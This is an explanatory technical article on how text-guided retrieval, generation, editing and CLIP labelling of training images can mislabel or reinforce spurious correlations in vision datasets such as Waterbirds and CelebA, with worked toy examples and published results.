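# Risks of Using Language-Guided Tools to Select, Label and Generate Training Images for Vision Models

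## How text came to choose and label training images

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "waterbird" or "landbird". It learns from training images labelled with the correct class. Standard training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM) in research papers, adjusts the classifier to make its average error over all those images as small as possible. This procedure does not distinguish the features that make a bird a waterbird from features that merely appear alongside waterbirds. If most of the waterbirds in the training set are on lakes, the classifier can easily lower its average error by detecting lakes.

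A spurious correlation is a link in the training data between a class and a feature that does not make an image belong to that class. A classifier that recognizes waterbirds by the lake instead of the bird has learned a shortcut. One common remedy is to add pictures that break the link, such as waterbirds in forests and landbirds at sea. The problem arose because such pictures are scarce, so researchers now obtain many of them with text-guided tools. Some tools search captioned images, some generate pictures from written prompts, and some edit existing photographs according to written instructions. The text often also serves as the label, so a picture generated from the prompt "a waterbird in a forest" enters the training set with that label even if it shows something else.

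### Waterbirds, and what an average hides

The standard test case for the problem is the Waterbirds dataset. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The backgrounds show either water (ocean or lake) or land (two kinds of forest). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear against water and 95% of landbirds against land.

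A group is the set of images that share one class and one value of the correlated feature, so two classes and two backgrounds make four groups. Waterbirds on land and landbirds on water are the minority groups because they go against the correlation. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

Sagawa and colleagues took a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, and gave it standard training on this set. It classified 97.3% of test images correctly on average. On the group where it did worst, it managed 60.0%. That lower number is the worst-group accuracy:

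worst-group accuracy = the minimum, over all groups, of the classifier's accuracy within the group

The network had classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but it had not learned enough from these rare images to do well on new ones. When the researchers stopped training after one pass through the data, average accuracy was still 93.8%, while worst-group accuracy was 6.7%.

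A classifier can have high average accuracy and still do badly on a small group of images, because Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's test accuracy by its share of the training set. Waterbirds on land make up 56 of the 4,795 training images, or 1.2%, so a classifier could misclassify every test image of a waterbird on land and lose only 1.2 points of average accuracy. This weighting is reasonable for estimating accuracy on new data with the same imbalance, but the resulting average is a poor guide to accuracy in places where waterbirds are often on land.

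The same researchers found this pattern in CelebA, a collection of ordinary celebrity photographs in which most blond people are women, so the pattern is not limited to images with pasted birds. Blond men appeared in 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. Standard training reached 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% on the worst group.

Their remedy, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), minimises the error of the worst group instead of the average error. Combined with early stopping, it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 6.7% to 86.0%. But it needs a group label on every training image, and it adds no images, so the classifier still sees only the 56 waterbirds on land. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) notes that methods relying on group labels are limited because the labels are often missing and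 a small group covers too little of the variety within it. These limits are a reason to add new images, and text is the easiest way to specify them.

### Choosing images by text

People used words to pick training images before the current tools existed. The makers of ImageNet, for years the main benchmark of computer vision, found candidate images through web image search and then hired people to filter them. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), Radford, Kim and colleagues used the text paired with each image to select it. They gathered 400 million image-text pairs from the internet whose text contained at least one of 500,000 queries, with at most 20,000 pairs per query, and trained a model called CLIP on them.

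CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for texts. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers, and both networks produce lists of the same length. CLIP scores an image against a text by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is higher the more closely the two point in the same direction. It trains on batches of 32,768 image-text pairs, learning to raise the similarity of the true pairs and lower that of the mismatched combinations. To classify a photograph, a user embeds "a photo of a waterbird" and "a photo of a landbird" and picks the text that scores higher against it. The training task doesn't specify which part of an image should determine the score, so if captions about ducks usually accompany pictures of ponds, CLIP can learn to use the pond to match an image to its caption.

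Researchers soon used CLIP to filter other datasets. *LAION-400M* (2021) collected images and their captions from web pages and dropped every pair whose cosine similarity, as computed by CLIP, was below 0.3, a threshold chosen by inspecting examples. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) reports that this step reduced some 50 billion pairs to about 5 billion for the larger LAION-5B. *LAION-5B* (2022) acknowledges that cosine similarity is only a heuristic and that filtering by it might exacerbate the biases CLIP already has.

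Selecting images by text can make a dataset more varied. Shirali and Hardt (2023), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, rebuilt most of ImageNet's classes by searching only the captions in LAION-400M. In almost two-thirds of the classes, the images were significantly more varied than ImageNet's own, and models trained on ImageNet were 5 to 12 percentage points less accurate on the new images than on ImageNet. Their explanation is that people who see the candidate images can favour typical-looking ones. A caption contains far less information than the image, so selecting by caption cannot use anything the caption leaves out.

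A search for captions containing "duck" does not favour ducks on water, but most ducks in web images are surrounded by water, so the results keep that spurious correlation. The search also does not check whether the picture shows a duck.

### Making images from text

Most text-to-image models in this field are diffusion models. In training, the developer adds random noise to real images and the network learns to predict the noise. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each of many steps until a picture remains. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) moved this process into a compressed version of the image, which a decoder expands into pixels at the end. Stable Diffusion, the generator in many of the experiments on spurious correlations, uses this design. The prompt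 enters through cross-attention, which lets the network draw on the prompt's words for each part of the image at every step.

How hard the prompt pulls depends on a setting called guidance strength. In the method that Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced, the model makes two noise predictions at each step, one with the prompt and one without, and then exaggerates the difference:

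guided prediction = (1 + w) × prediction with prompt − w × prediction without prompt

At w = 0 the prompt has its ordinary influence. As w grows, individual images improve and match the prompt more closely, but they also become more alike. *Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance* (2025) describes the technique as standard in most diffusion models. It still reduces variety. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) reports that in experiments with Stable Diffusion 1.4, measures of diversity fell as the guidance weight rose from 3.5 to 7.5.

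The loss of variety matters here because the images are used for training. Ho and Salimans were inspired by an earlier method that favours images a classifier would confidently match to the prompt. If water helps make a picture recognisable as a waterbird, stronger guidance on the prompt "a waterbird" should produce more water in the images. This is inferred from the method, not measured, and Ho and Salimans caution that their formula need not correspond exactly to any classifier.

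### From a named correlation to a retrained classifier

Attempts to break a spurious correlation with these tools mostly follow the same order, though individual methods skip or merge steps:

1. Name the correlation, for instance that waterbirds come with water.
2. Label the groups, so that it is clear which combinations are rare.
3. Obtain counter-examples, which are images from the rare groups. Retrieval finds real ones with a query, generation makes them from a prompt, and editing changes an existing photograph.
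4. Filter out the images that went wrong.
5. Retrain the classifier on the old and new images together.

*Diversify Your Vision Datasets with Automatic Diffusion-Based Augmentation* (Dunlap, Umino and colleagues, 2023) proposes ALIA, a method that uses text to guide much of this process. For a dataset of bird photographs, a captioning model first describes the images. The language model GPT-4 condenses 200 of the captions into fewer than ten settings, such as "perched on a fence", without mentioning any species. Stable Diffusion then edits the photographs to fit those settings. CLIP filters out results that no longer look like a bird, a classifier trained on the original photographs removes subtler failures, and a sample of the remaining images joins the training set. The researchers looked at small samples of edits to choose the editing strength, but nobody inspects the individual images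 that go into training.

Their labels are therefore partly text-derived. A text-derived label comes from the prompt, query or caption that produced or found the image, without anyone checking the picture. In pure generation, the prompt supplies both the class ("waterbird") and the background ("on land"). In editing, the class comes from the original photograph and only the new background comes from the instruction. Either way, a text-derived label is right only if the tool followed the text.

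There is good reason to doubt that these tools always separate an object from its usual background, because they learned from the same web, where ducks often appear with ponds. In *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023) measured the similarity between CLIP's class prompts and prompts that describe only a background. The landbird prompt had a similarity of 0.75 to land and 0.66 to water; the waterbird prompt had 0.65 to land and 0.70 to water. When CLIP sorted the Waterbirds images using only the class names, the larger of two versions reached 84.4% accuracy on average and 45.3% on the worst group, and the smaller one reached 77.3% and 39.6%. A tool with this weakness is a poor judge of whether a picture shows a waterbird on land, which is what someone repairing Waterbirds would need it to determine.

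These are early CLIP models. Newer vision-language models (models that relate images to text, including chat models that accept pictures) are much more capable, but they still rely on spurious correlations. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large ones on 124 spurious patterns from real-world questions about images and found that even the best frequently relied on those patterns. *SPELUNKA* (2026) also describes such models as prone to spurious correlations.

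### A toy dataset and three ways to spoil it

It helps to have round numbers. Take a training set of 2,000 real photographs with the same skew as Waterbirds but equal classes:

| | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 950 | 50 |
| Landbirds | 50 | 950 |

A classifier that uses only the background, labeling an image "waterbird" whenever it contains water, gets 1,900 of the 2,000 images right. Its average accuracy is 95%, but its worst-group accuracy is zero. Adding 900 waterbirds on land and 900 landbirds on water would bring each of the four groups to 950 images. Half the images with water would then show landbirds, and the background rule would have only 50% accuracy. This assumes that all 1,800 new images match their text.

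Suppose instead that some of the added images have the wrong class label. If a prompt asks for a waterbird in a forest and the generator draws a songbird there, the image enters the training set labeled as a waterbird. Editing can cause the same error by changing the bird along with its surroundings, which Dunlap and colleagues call class corruption. If this happens to one in ten of the 900 supposed waterbirds on land, the set gains 90 landbirds labeled as waterbirds, more than the 50 real photographs the group started with.

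A group label can be wrong even when the class label is right, because the background in the image may not match the one recorded. Dunlap and colleagues describe edits that leave the image nearly unchanged, so a waterbird that should have been moved to a forest is still on a lake. The image is still correctly labeled as a waterbird, but it adds another example of the correlation the edit was meant to break. If 300 of the 900 edits fail in this way, the set holds 1,250 waterbirds on water and 650 on land, although the records show 950 of each, and 66% of waterbirds are still on water. If all 900 fail, 1,850 of the 1,900 waterbirds are on water, which raises the share from 95% at the start to 97%.

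The mistake carries over to any later step that relies on the group labels, whether to balance the groups or to report worst-group accuracy. Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar (2025) warn in *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation* that balancing with images that lack the intended properties can be harmful, and their method prunes its generated images before retraining.

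Comparing each picture with its label would reveal both kinds of error. New cues are harder to catch, because every label can be correct. Dunlap and colleagues encountered one when working with photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. Many of the real images had watermarks or timestamps, and the images generated from text usually did not, so the researchers cropped the top and bottom off every picture before training. Without the crop, a model could have recognised a class with many generated images partly by its missing timestamps. The same thing could happen in the toy dataset even if all four groups had 950 images and every bird and background was labelled correctly. Of the 950 waterbirds on land, 900 would come from the tool, and any visible trace of their origin, such as a texture typical of generated images, could become a new shortcut.

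## Finding the correlation and labelling the groups automatically

Waterbirds was built with a spurious correlation between background and class, so anyone repairing it already knows the problem. Owners of ordinary photo collections usually don't know which features correlate with which classes, or which images contain those features. Text-guided tools can help with both. A captioning model describes the images, a language model or keyword counter picks out possibly spurious features, and a vision-language model marks the images that contain each one. Nobody has to look at the images, so mistakes in the captions or the marking carry over into every later step.

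### Searching the captions for suspects

One way to find the correlation is to examine a classifier's mistakes. *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (Younghyun Kim, Sangwoo Mo and colleagues, 2024) presents Bias-to-Text (B2T), which captions the images that a classifier got wrong and runs conventional keyword-extraction algorithms over the captions. A word that recurs in the captions may name whatever misled the classifier. This requires mistakes to study, and the network that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds classified every training image correctly, so a search among its mistakes would need images it had not trained on.

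Zhao, Kumano and Yamasaki (2024), in *Language-guided Detection and Mitigation of Unknown Dataset Bias*, caption the whole training set instead. GPT-4 then lists, for each class, the words that appear disproportionately often in its captions. Some of these words are useless because they fit every class equally well, so CLIP scores each one:

class specificity of a keyword = its average similarity to images of the class − its average similarity to images of the other classes

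For Waterbirds and the celebrity photographs of CelebA, Zhao and colleagues kept the five highest-scoring keywords for each class. Without this check, the lists for both kinds of bird included "bird" and "biological species". With it, the waterbird keywords were "beach", "lake", "water", "seagull" and "pond", and the landbird keywords were "forest", "woods", "rainforest", "tree branch" and "tree". In their comparison, B2T's waterbird list also contained "tail" and "dog".

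The score doesn't distinguish spurious keywords from features that define the class. It measures how strongly a word goes with a class, and the defining features go with it most strongly. Their own results include examples of this. The keyword "seagull" isn't spurious, because a seagull is a waterbird. The list for blond people in CelebA included "blonde hair", which is what the classifier should detect. Someone who took the list at face value might try to stop the classifier from relying on blond hair. Separating the two kinds of keyword requires knowing what the class means, which takes a person or a language model's general knowledge.

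A list like this also describes the dataset, not the classifier. Beaches may be common in the waterbird photographs even if the classifier does not use them.

### Removing one thing at a time

*ASPIRE* (Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a classifier uses a feature by removing it. The method first trains a ResNet-50 in the standard way, then randomly samples training images that the model classifies correctly. (The introduction refers to misclassified images, but the method section and the algorithm both use correctly classified ones.) Such a classifier is expected to do best on images that follow the correlation, so most of the sample should contain the spurious feature.

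The captioning model GIT describes each image in the sample, and GPT-4 splits the caption into foreground objects and a background, leaving out the class itself. For example, a photograph of the class "dog sled" has the caption "A man with two dogs and a sled in the snow". GPT-4 returns the man and the dogs as objects, the snow as the background, and a desert as a contrasting background.

ASPIRE then removes each object, using one model to locate it by name, a second to trace its outline, and a third to erase it and fill the gap. Separately, InstructPix2Pix, an editor that follows written instructions, changes the snow to desert. The classifier then labels each edited image. If its prediction is no longer "dog sled", ASPIRE keeps the image and records the removed object or background as a suspected spurious feature of the class. It merges phrases with nearly the same meaning, such as "dog"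 and "two dogs", and keeps the three most frequent features for each class.

For dog sleds, these were dogs, snowy landscapes and snow. For waterbirds, they were lakes and ponds, beaches and sand, and water. This is better evidence than a word count because it shows that the classifier's prediction depends on what was removed.

A changed prediction is good evidence of a shortcut only if the edit leaves the class intact. In Hard ImageNet, a set of 15 classes with several spurious features each, the top suspected spurious features for the class "space bar" were the keyboard, the number pad and the mouse. Painting out a keyboard normally removes its space bar too, and a classifier that then stops predicting "space bar" is right to do so. Ghosh and colleagues report similar failures. When they wanted to remove a person wearing glasses, the glasses sometimes disappeared too, and InstructPix2Pix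 sometimes altered the foreground object when the background had to change a lot. In these cases the changed prediction is not evidence of a shortcut, but ASPIRE treats it as evidence and keeps the damaged image under its old class label.

Ghosh and colleagues also use the edited images to adapt Stable Diffusion by textual inversion, which adjusts only the embedding of a single word, here the class name. They want "dog sled" to produce sleds that look like the training photographs but have no dogs. Asking for a sled without dogs in the prompt often fails, because generators tend to ignore negation. The adapted generator still produced dogs in some cases, which Ghosh and colleagues attribute to the small number of edited images. They add the generated images to the training set and retrain the classifier.

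On Waterbirds, the researchers added 240 generated images, matching the number of minority images in the training set. Worst-group accuracy under standard training rose from 74.4% to 78.7%, while average accuracy fell from 96.9% to 89.6%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 43.4% to 50.5%, with almost no change in the average. The largest gain was on Hard ImageNet, whose training set has no minority images. The researchers doubled the size of that training set, and worst-group accuracy rose from 12.6% to 50.1%. ASPIRE finds suspected correlations without group labels, but the researchers used labels to decide how many images to add on the benchmarks that have them. They suggest that a search over different amounts could replace this use of labels.

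Ghosh and colleagues show why it matters to find the correlation first by comparing their method with one by Azizi and colleagues, which generates images without trying to remove any features. Adding those images to standard training lowered worst-group accuracy on all four datasets, including from 74.4% to 71.8% on Waterbirds and from 43.4% to 36.2% on CelebA. Ghosh and colleagues explain that such a method reproduces the features of the images it starts from, so it adds more images with the spurious features.

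They also removed ASPIRE's steps one at a time. The full method's worst-group accuracy averaged 71.8% across the datasets. It fell to 70.7% without the search for spurious objects and to 66.4% without the search for spurious backgrounds. (Their text swaps these two figures.) Training directly on the edited images, with no generated ones, gave 65.8%. The background search probably matters so much because two of the four benchmarks, Waterbirds and a set of indoor and outdoor dogs, use the background as their spurious feature.

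### Features that captions leave out

All these methods can find only features that appear in a caption. Zhao and colleagues give the example of hair length, which generated captions seldom include, so a correlation between gender and long hair would be hard to detect. A user could instruct the model to describe hair length, but would think to do so only if they already suspected that it was correlated with gender.

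Whether captions reveal a correlation depends on whether the captioning model mentions the feature, not on how easily the feature can be cut out of the picture. In Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits where each digit usually has its own colour, the colour can't be separated from the digit, but the captions named it and Zhao and colleagues recovered most of the correlations. The wildlife photographs that Dunlap and colleagues worked with had timestamps printed on them, and a caption about a deer at night could easily omit these. A caption could also omit a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on its X-rays. Texture is even harder to detect this way, because "a bird in a forest" is a correct caption whether the classifier relies on the trees or on a fine pattern in the leaves.

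A classifier can also fail on a subgroup that the captions have no word for. Suppose the classifier always misclassifies one rare species of waterbird, and the captioning model calls every species "a bird". Then no keyword separates the rare species from the others. These cases follow from how the methods work, but neither ASPIRE nor Zhao and colleagues tested anything like them.

### Marking the images with CLIP

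Once a feature has a name, every training image needs a group label. In *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used CLIP to assign these labels. For Waterbirds, CLIP chose between "in a forest" and "on water" for each image. They checked these labels against the true ones and reported the accuracy in the group where CLIP did worst.

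With the larger of two CLIP models, that accuracy was 72.0% for the background in Waterbirds, 97.1% for gender in CelebA, and 85.3% for indoor and outdoor scenes in MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs. The smaller model was slightly less accurate on all three. So CLIP labelled gender in portraits accurately, but it gave the wrong background to 28% of the images in one of the four Waterbirds groups.

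Older ways of guessing the groups did far worse. Clustering the images by their CLIP embeddings reached 17.9% in the worst Waterbirds group, and treating the images that a standard classifier gets wrong as the minority reached 16.1%. Neither method is given a description of the feature to look for, as CLIP is when it labels the groups. CLIP's advantage therefore depends on someone naming the right feature. Jiang and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with the need for CLIP to be able to recognise that feature.

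CLIP probably makes more mistakes on some groups than others, because it can match a bird's name to the bird's usual background. In *SAGE*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the larger CLIP model to name the birds in Waterbirds. It was right for 88.6% of images on average but for only 27.6% of the worst group. Jiang and colleagues got a higher figure of 43.2% for the worst group with the same model, but the gap from the average was still large.

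These figures are for naming the bird, but a group label requires naming the background. The same association should also work in reverse. If CLIP has learned to connect ducks with water, a duck in a forest slightly raises the score of "a bird on water", even though the picture contains no water. When a duck is on a lake, the bird and the background both raise the score of the correct label, so CLIP is unlikely to get it wrong.

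This makes the procedure partly circular. The group labels are meant to identify the images that contradict the spurious correlation, and a labeller that relies on the same correlation will make most of its errors on those images. Jiang and colleagues' 72.0% is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it, because they do not report which group the figure belongs to.

### When accurate labels give a half-wrong group

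The minority group would be at risk even if CLIP made few mistakes, simply because it is so small. Take the 1,000 waterbirds in the toy dataset, 950 on water and 50 on land. Suppose that CLIP marks 4% of those on water as "land" and 20% of those on land as "water". (These rates are made up for the example.)

| | Marked "water" | Marked "land" |
|---|---|---|
| Really on water | 912 | 38 |
| Really on land | 10 | 40 |

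The "land" group now has 78 images, of which only 40 (51%) show a bird on land. Yet 952 of the 1,000 labels are correct, an accuracy of 95.2%. Labelling every waterbird "water" without looking at the images would be 95.0% accurate, so overall accuracy is almost no help in judging whether the labels are useful.

The general formula is

share of the "land" group really on land = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

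where p is the true share of waterbirds on land (0.05), s is the share of those that CLIP marks correctly (0.8), and f is the share of waterbirds on water that it wrongly marks as "land" (0.04). Because p is so small, the result depends mostly on f. If CLIP made half as many mistakes on the 50 birds on land, the share would rise only from 51% to 54%. Half as many mistakes on the 950 birds on water would raise it to 68%. A labeller therefore has to be very accurate on the common images before its list of rare ones can be trusted.

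### Larger models and stricter thresholds

An obvious remedy is to use a better model. Jiang and colleagues used CLIP models of the original 2021 type, and many newer ones exist. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) compared 194 publicly available models of this kind, with between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters. It tested them on ImageNet, on hair colour in CelebA, and on UrbanCars, where an urban or country car appears on an urban or country background beside an object such as a traffic light or a cow. The background and the object are both spurious features, so UrbanCars has eight groups.

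The rank correlation between a model's size and its accuracy would be 1 if larger models always did better and 0 if size had no consistent effect. It was 0.68 for average accuracy on ImageNet and 0.48 for worst-group accuracy on CelebA. On UrbanCars it was 0.05, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Sarridis and colleagues compared models that differed only in size. Moving to a larger model raised ImageNet accuracy by 2.6 points on average and lowered worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars by 4.2 points. UrbanCars had 12 gains and 13 losses, so this is not evidence that larger models are reliably worse. The correlation between size and accuracy was 0.52 in the group where background and object both agreed with the car, but only 0.16 where both conflicted with it. Sarridis and colleagues conclude that larger models seem to be better at exploiting context, which helps only when the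 context points to the right answer.

The training data made more difference. Models trained on one carefully filtered dataset of about 2 billion image-text pairs averaged 78.7% on the worst UrbanCars group, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered set of similar size. The best model on both bias benchmarks reached 86.4% on UrbanCars and 89.2% on CelebA, while models trained on the original CLIP data averaged 48.7% and 70.6%. Someone who labels groups today can do much better than with the original CLIP, but ImageNet scores are not a reliable guide to which model to use. Three models within two points of each other on ImageNet scored 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% on the worst UrbanCars group.

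This evidence about group labels is all indirect, because the models had to name the type of car, not the background or the object. It still suggests that a labeller's accuracy on one correlation is a poor guide to its accuracy when several are present, and that the only safe check is a set of human-labelled images from the rare groups.

Another remedy would be to keep only the labels that CLIP assigns with high confidence. In *Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had CLIP classify ImageNet, where the classes are nearly equal in size. CLIP assigned more than 3,500 images to one class, about three times as many as the class contains, and raising the confidence threshold could make the imbalance worse. They studied class labels, not group labels, but a similar effect would be damaging here. If CLIP is least sure about waterbirds on land,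 a strict threshold would remove those images first. Wang and colleagues also warn that a model trained on such labels tends to reinforce the original errors.

### Training on rough labels

There is a good reply to these worries, which is that a training method may not need accurate group labels. Jiang and colleagues tested this directly. Their method leaves CLIP's two networks unchanged and learns only a short prompt for each class, giving different groups different weights during training:

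weight of an image in a group ∝ (1 / size of the group) × exp(η × average probability of misclassification in the group)

Each image gets more weight if its group is small or if the model performs poorly on that group, and η controls the strength of the second effect. A further step divides the weight equally between the classes. The researchers ran the same procedure with four sets of group labels. In the table, "labels" is the accuracy of the group labels in the group where they were least accurate, and "classifier" is the worst-group accuracy after training, both in per cent.

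| Source of group labels (Jiang and colleagues) | Waterbirds: labels | Waterbirds: classifier | CelebA: labels | CelebA: classifier | MetaShift: labels | MetaShift: classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | 17.9 | 47.8 | 62.4 | 83.9 | 13.3 | 92.3 |
| Mistakes of a standard classifier | 16.1 | 63.2 | 16.5 | 55.6 | 40.3 | 91.6 |
| CLIP | 72.0 | 86.5 | 97.1 | 88.4 | 85.3 | 93.8 |
| True labels | – | 87.1 | – | 88.3 | – | 92.3 |

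On Waterbirds, the classifier scored only 0.6 points lower with CLIP's labels than with the true ones, even though 28% of CLIP's labels were wrong in the worst group. But labels can be too rough, since the classifier reached only 47.8% with cluster labels, compared with 58.4% for ordinary prompt learning without group weights. MetaShift is a weak test of label quality, because even the very poor cluster labels did as well there as the true ones, and CLIP already had a worst-group accuracy of 90.8% without any training.

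The toy dataset helps explain why CLIP's labels are good enough. Suppose that training gives the two recorded groups of waterbirds equal total weight. Birds actually on land make up 51% of the "land" group and about 1% of the "water" group, so together they receive 26% of the weight, compared with 5% without reweighting and 50% with perfect labels. Even a mislabelled group therefore shifts a lot of weight to the right images. The 38 birds on water that were wrongly placed in the "land" group also gain weight, but this does no serious harm because their class label is still correct.

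Zhao and colleagues found much the same with group DRO, which minimises the error of the worst group. They used their keywords and CLIP to label the groups, and compared training on these labels with adding generated images. They generated the images with Stable Diffusion, using short prompts of the form "a photo of a {class} in {attribute}". They avoided longer prompts based on captions because the extra details might create new correlations. They added images until each class had the same share on every background, according to the CLIP labels, and then used standard training. The table gives worst-group accuracy followed by the average accuracy over the groups, in per cent.

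| Method (Zhao and colleagues) | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 34.31 / 69.83 | 53.52 / 70.25 |
| Group DRO, labels from B2T keywords | 88.94 / 91.42 | 87.24 / 90.60 |
| Group DRO, labels from their own keywords | 89.58 / 92.89 | 88.89 / 91.50 |
| Generated images, standard training | 87.34 / 92.28 | 86.80 / 92.76 |
| Group DRO, true labels | 88.65 / 92.51 | 91.67 / 92.86 |

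Training on CLIP's group labels beat adding generated images by about two points in worst-group accuracy on both datasets, and by 2.2 and 1.7 points with two other networks on CelebA. These differences are small. CelebA's test set has only 180 blond men, so if they are the worst group, two points correspond to about four photographs. The two approaches differ in their training procedure as well as their images, and both depend on the same labels. Still, the comparison provides no evidence that generating images is worth the extra effort on these benchmarks when CLIP's group labels are already available, although the generated images did give a better average over the groups on CelebA.

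(Results for standard training on Waterbirds differ widely between studies: 34.3% in the worst group here, 74.4% for Ghosh and colleagues, and 60.0% for Sagawa and colleagues. Gains are therefore comparable only within a study.)

Using rough labels to decide how many images to add is also fairly safe. In the toy dataset, the recorded counts are 922 waterbirds on water and 78 on land, so someone who wanted to balance them would add 844 images of waterbirds on land. If all of these matched their prompt, the set would actually contain 950 waterbirds on water and 894 on land, which is close to balanced.

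The mistakes matter much more when the recorded group serves as a source of examples. A generator adapted to the 78 supposed waterbirds on land would learn from 38 pictures of waterbirds on water. The mistakes also matter when the labels are used to measure success. On a test set with the same mixture and the same labelling errors, a classifier that looks only at the background would misclassify every waterbird that is really on land, so its true accuracy on that group would be zero. But it would get the 38 birds on water right, so its measured accuracy on the "land" group would be 49%. Jiang and colleagues got good results using CLIP's labels for both training and validation images, which suggests that such a measurement can be adequate for choosing between classifiers, even though it would be badly wrong as an estimate of how often the chosen one fails.

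## Retrieving real images with text queries

Once someone knows which groups are rare, the next step is to find more images of them. In the toy dataset, that means finding 900 waterbirds on land and 900 landbirds on water. The web has many photographs of both, and retrieval searches for them in a pool, a large collection of captioned images. The photographs it finds are real, but their labels still come from text.

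### Caption search and embedding search

Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, used two retrieval rules to collect training images from LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B. Caption search works on the words alone:

images for class c = every image in the pool whose caption contains the name of c

The name found in the caption becomes the image's label. Geng and colleagues searched all 2 billion captions for the names of aircraft models and had 139,000 images after filtering.

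Embedding search uses CLIP. A query such as "a photo of a waterbird" becomes an embedding, and the search looks for its nearest neighbours:

images for query q = the k images most similar to q, plus the k images whose captions are most similar to q

Every retrieved image gets the class named in the query as its label. Geng and colleagues wrote several queries per class and set k to 500 for ImageNet and 2,000 for their other four datasets, aiming for roughly 10,000 images per class. After either kind of search, they kept the 30% of images in each class that CLIP scored as most similar to the class name.

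For each dataset, they picked whichever rule gave better accuracy on validation images. This was caption search for aircraft and flowers, and embedding search for ImageNet, car models and textures. Embedding search has an advantage for textures because few people would caption a photograph "lined texture".

When the wanted images are scarce, caption search returns only those that match, if any, while embedding search always returns the k nearest images, however poor the match. If a pool contains 300 images of waterbirds in forests and k is 2,000, at least 1,700 of the images that embedding search returns will show something else. Keeping only the closest 30% leaves 600 images, at least half of which are wrong.

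### Where the labels go wrong

Many class names have a second meaning. A caption search for "crane" finds building sites as well as birds, and an embedding search does too unless the query adds the word "bird". Hong and colleagues, in *Who's in and who's out?*, searched web captions for "white" and "black" to study how a dataset represents people, and found that the words overwhelmingly described clothing. Taken literally, the caption rule also matches parts of words, such as "tern" in "pattern" and "loon" in "balloon".

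Captions also mention things that are not in the picture. Most captions in these pools are alt text, which describes an image on a web page for readers who can't see it. Hong and colleagues cite a survey of the million most popular websites in which 22.1% of home-page images had no alt text, and 10.9% of those with alt text had something useless such as "blank". Website owners also write alt text to attract search engines. A lakeside hotel might put "ducks, lake and forest walks" on a photograph of a bedroom, and a caption search for "duck" would add that photograph to the training set labeled as a waterbird.

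Searches can also miss relevant images. A search for the word "waterbird" misses a photograph captioned "mallard at dusk", even though a mallard is a waterbird. CLIP also has difficulty with broad terms. *Using Hierarchical Controlled Vocabularies to Understand CLIP Retrieval Failures* (2026) cites earlier work in which CLIP ranked the right image first about one-fifth as often for conceptual queries as for queries worded like captions, and performed worst on the most general concepts. Searching by species should therefore help with both rules, although the results then depend on who chose the species.

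One image can also enter the training set under two labels. If a caption reads "a heron and a crow on a branch", caption search retrieves the picture once as a heron and once as a crow, and Geng and colleagues kept both copies. A classifier separating waterbirds from landbirds would then train on the same image with both labels, and could do no better than give each a probability of 50%. Embedding search can produce the same conflict when a picture lies close to the queries for two classes. This is likely for a duck in a forest, because the bird matches the waterbird query and the trees match the landbird query. Images that break the usual correlation between bird and background would therefore be especially prone to double labels, though Geng and colleagues did not measure this.

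### Why rare combinations are the hardest to find

Repairing the toy dataset requires finding pictures that show both a waterbird and a forest. A caption search can include both words, but Ye and colleagues note that a caption may name only the main object. If a photo of a mallard in a forest is captioned only "mallard", a search for "mallard" and "forest" will miss it, while a search for "mallard" alone will mostly return mallards on water.

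Embedding search doesn't need the caption to mention the forest, but rarity works against it. Suppose that a pool holds 500 waterbirds in forests, 50,000 waterbirds on water and 50,000 landbirds in forests. Suppose too that a query for "a waterbird in a forest" finds 400 of the 500 and lets in only 2% of each of the other groups. (These rates are invented.) It returns 2,400 images:

| What the picture shows | Images returned | Consequence |
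|---|---|---|
| Waterbird in a forest | 400 | Breaks the correlation |
| Waterbird on water | 1,000 | Strengthens the correlation |
| Landbird in a forest | 1,000 | Carries the wrong class label |

Only 17% of the results match the query. If someone drew the 900 supposed waterbirds on land for the toy dataset from these results, about 150 would be correct, 375 would show waterbirds on water and 375 would show landbirds. The training set would then contain 575 images labelled "waterbird" with a land background, counting the original 50, and 65% of them would show landbirds. A classifier trained on this set would learn mostly from wrong labels in the group that the search was supposed to repair.

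Whether CLIP lets in so many partial matches depends on how it handles a phrase. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested this in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, using pictures of two objects. For an orange square and a blue triangle, CLIP had to choose between the correct caption and one with the colours swapped, "a blue square and an orange triangle". Guessing would give 50%. CLIP scored 58% on test images of simple coloured shapes, and 53% and 50% on two sets of computer-rendered animals. It recognised the colours and objects but could hardly tell which colour belonged to which object.

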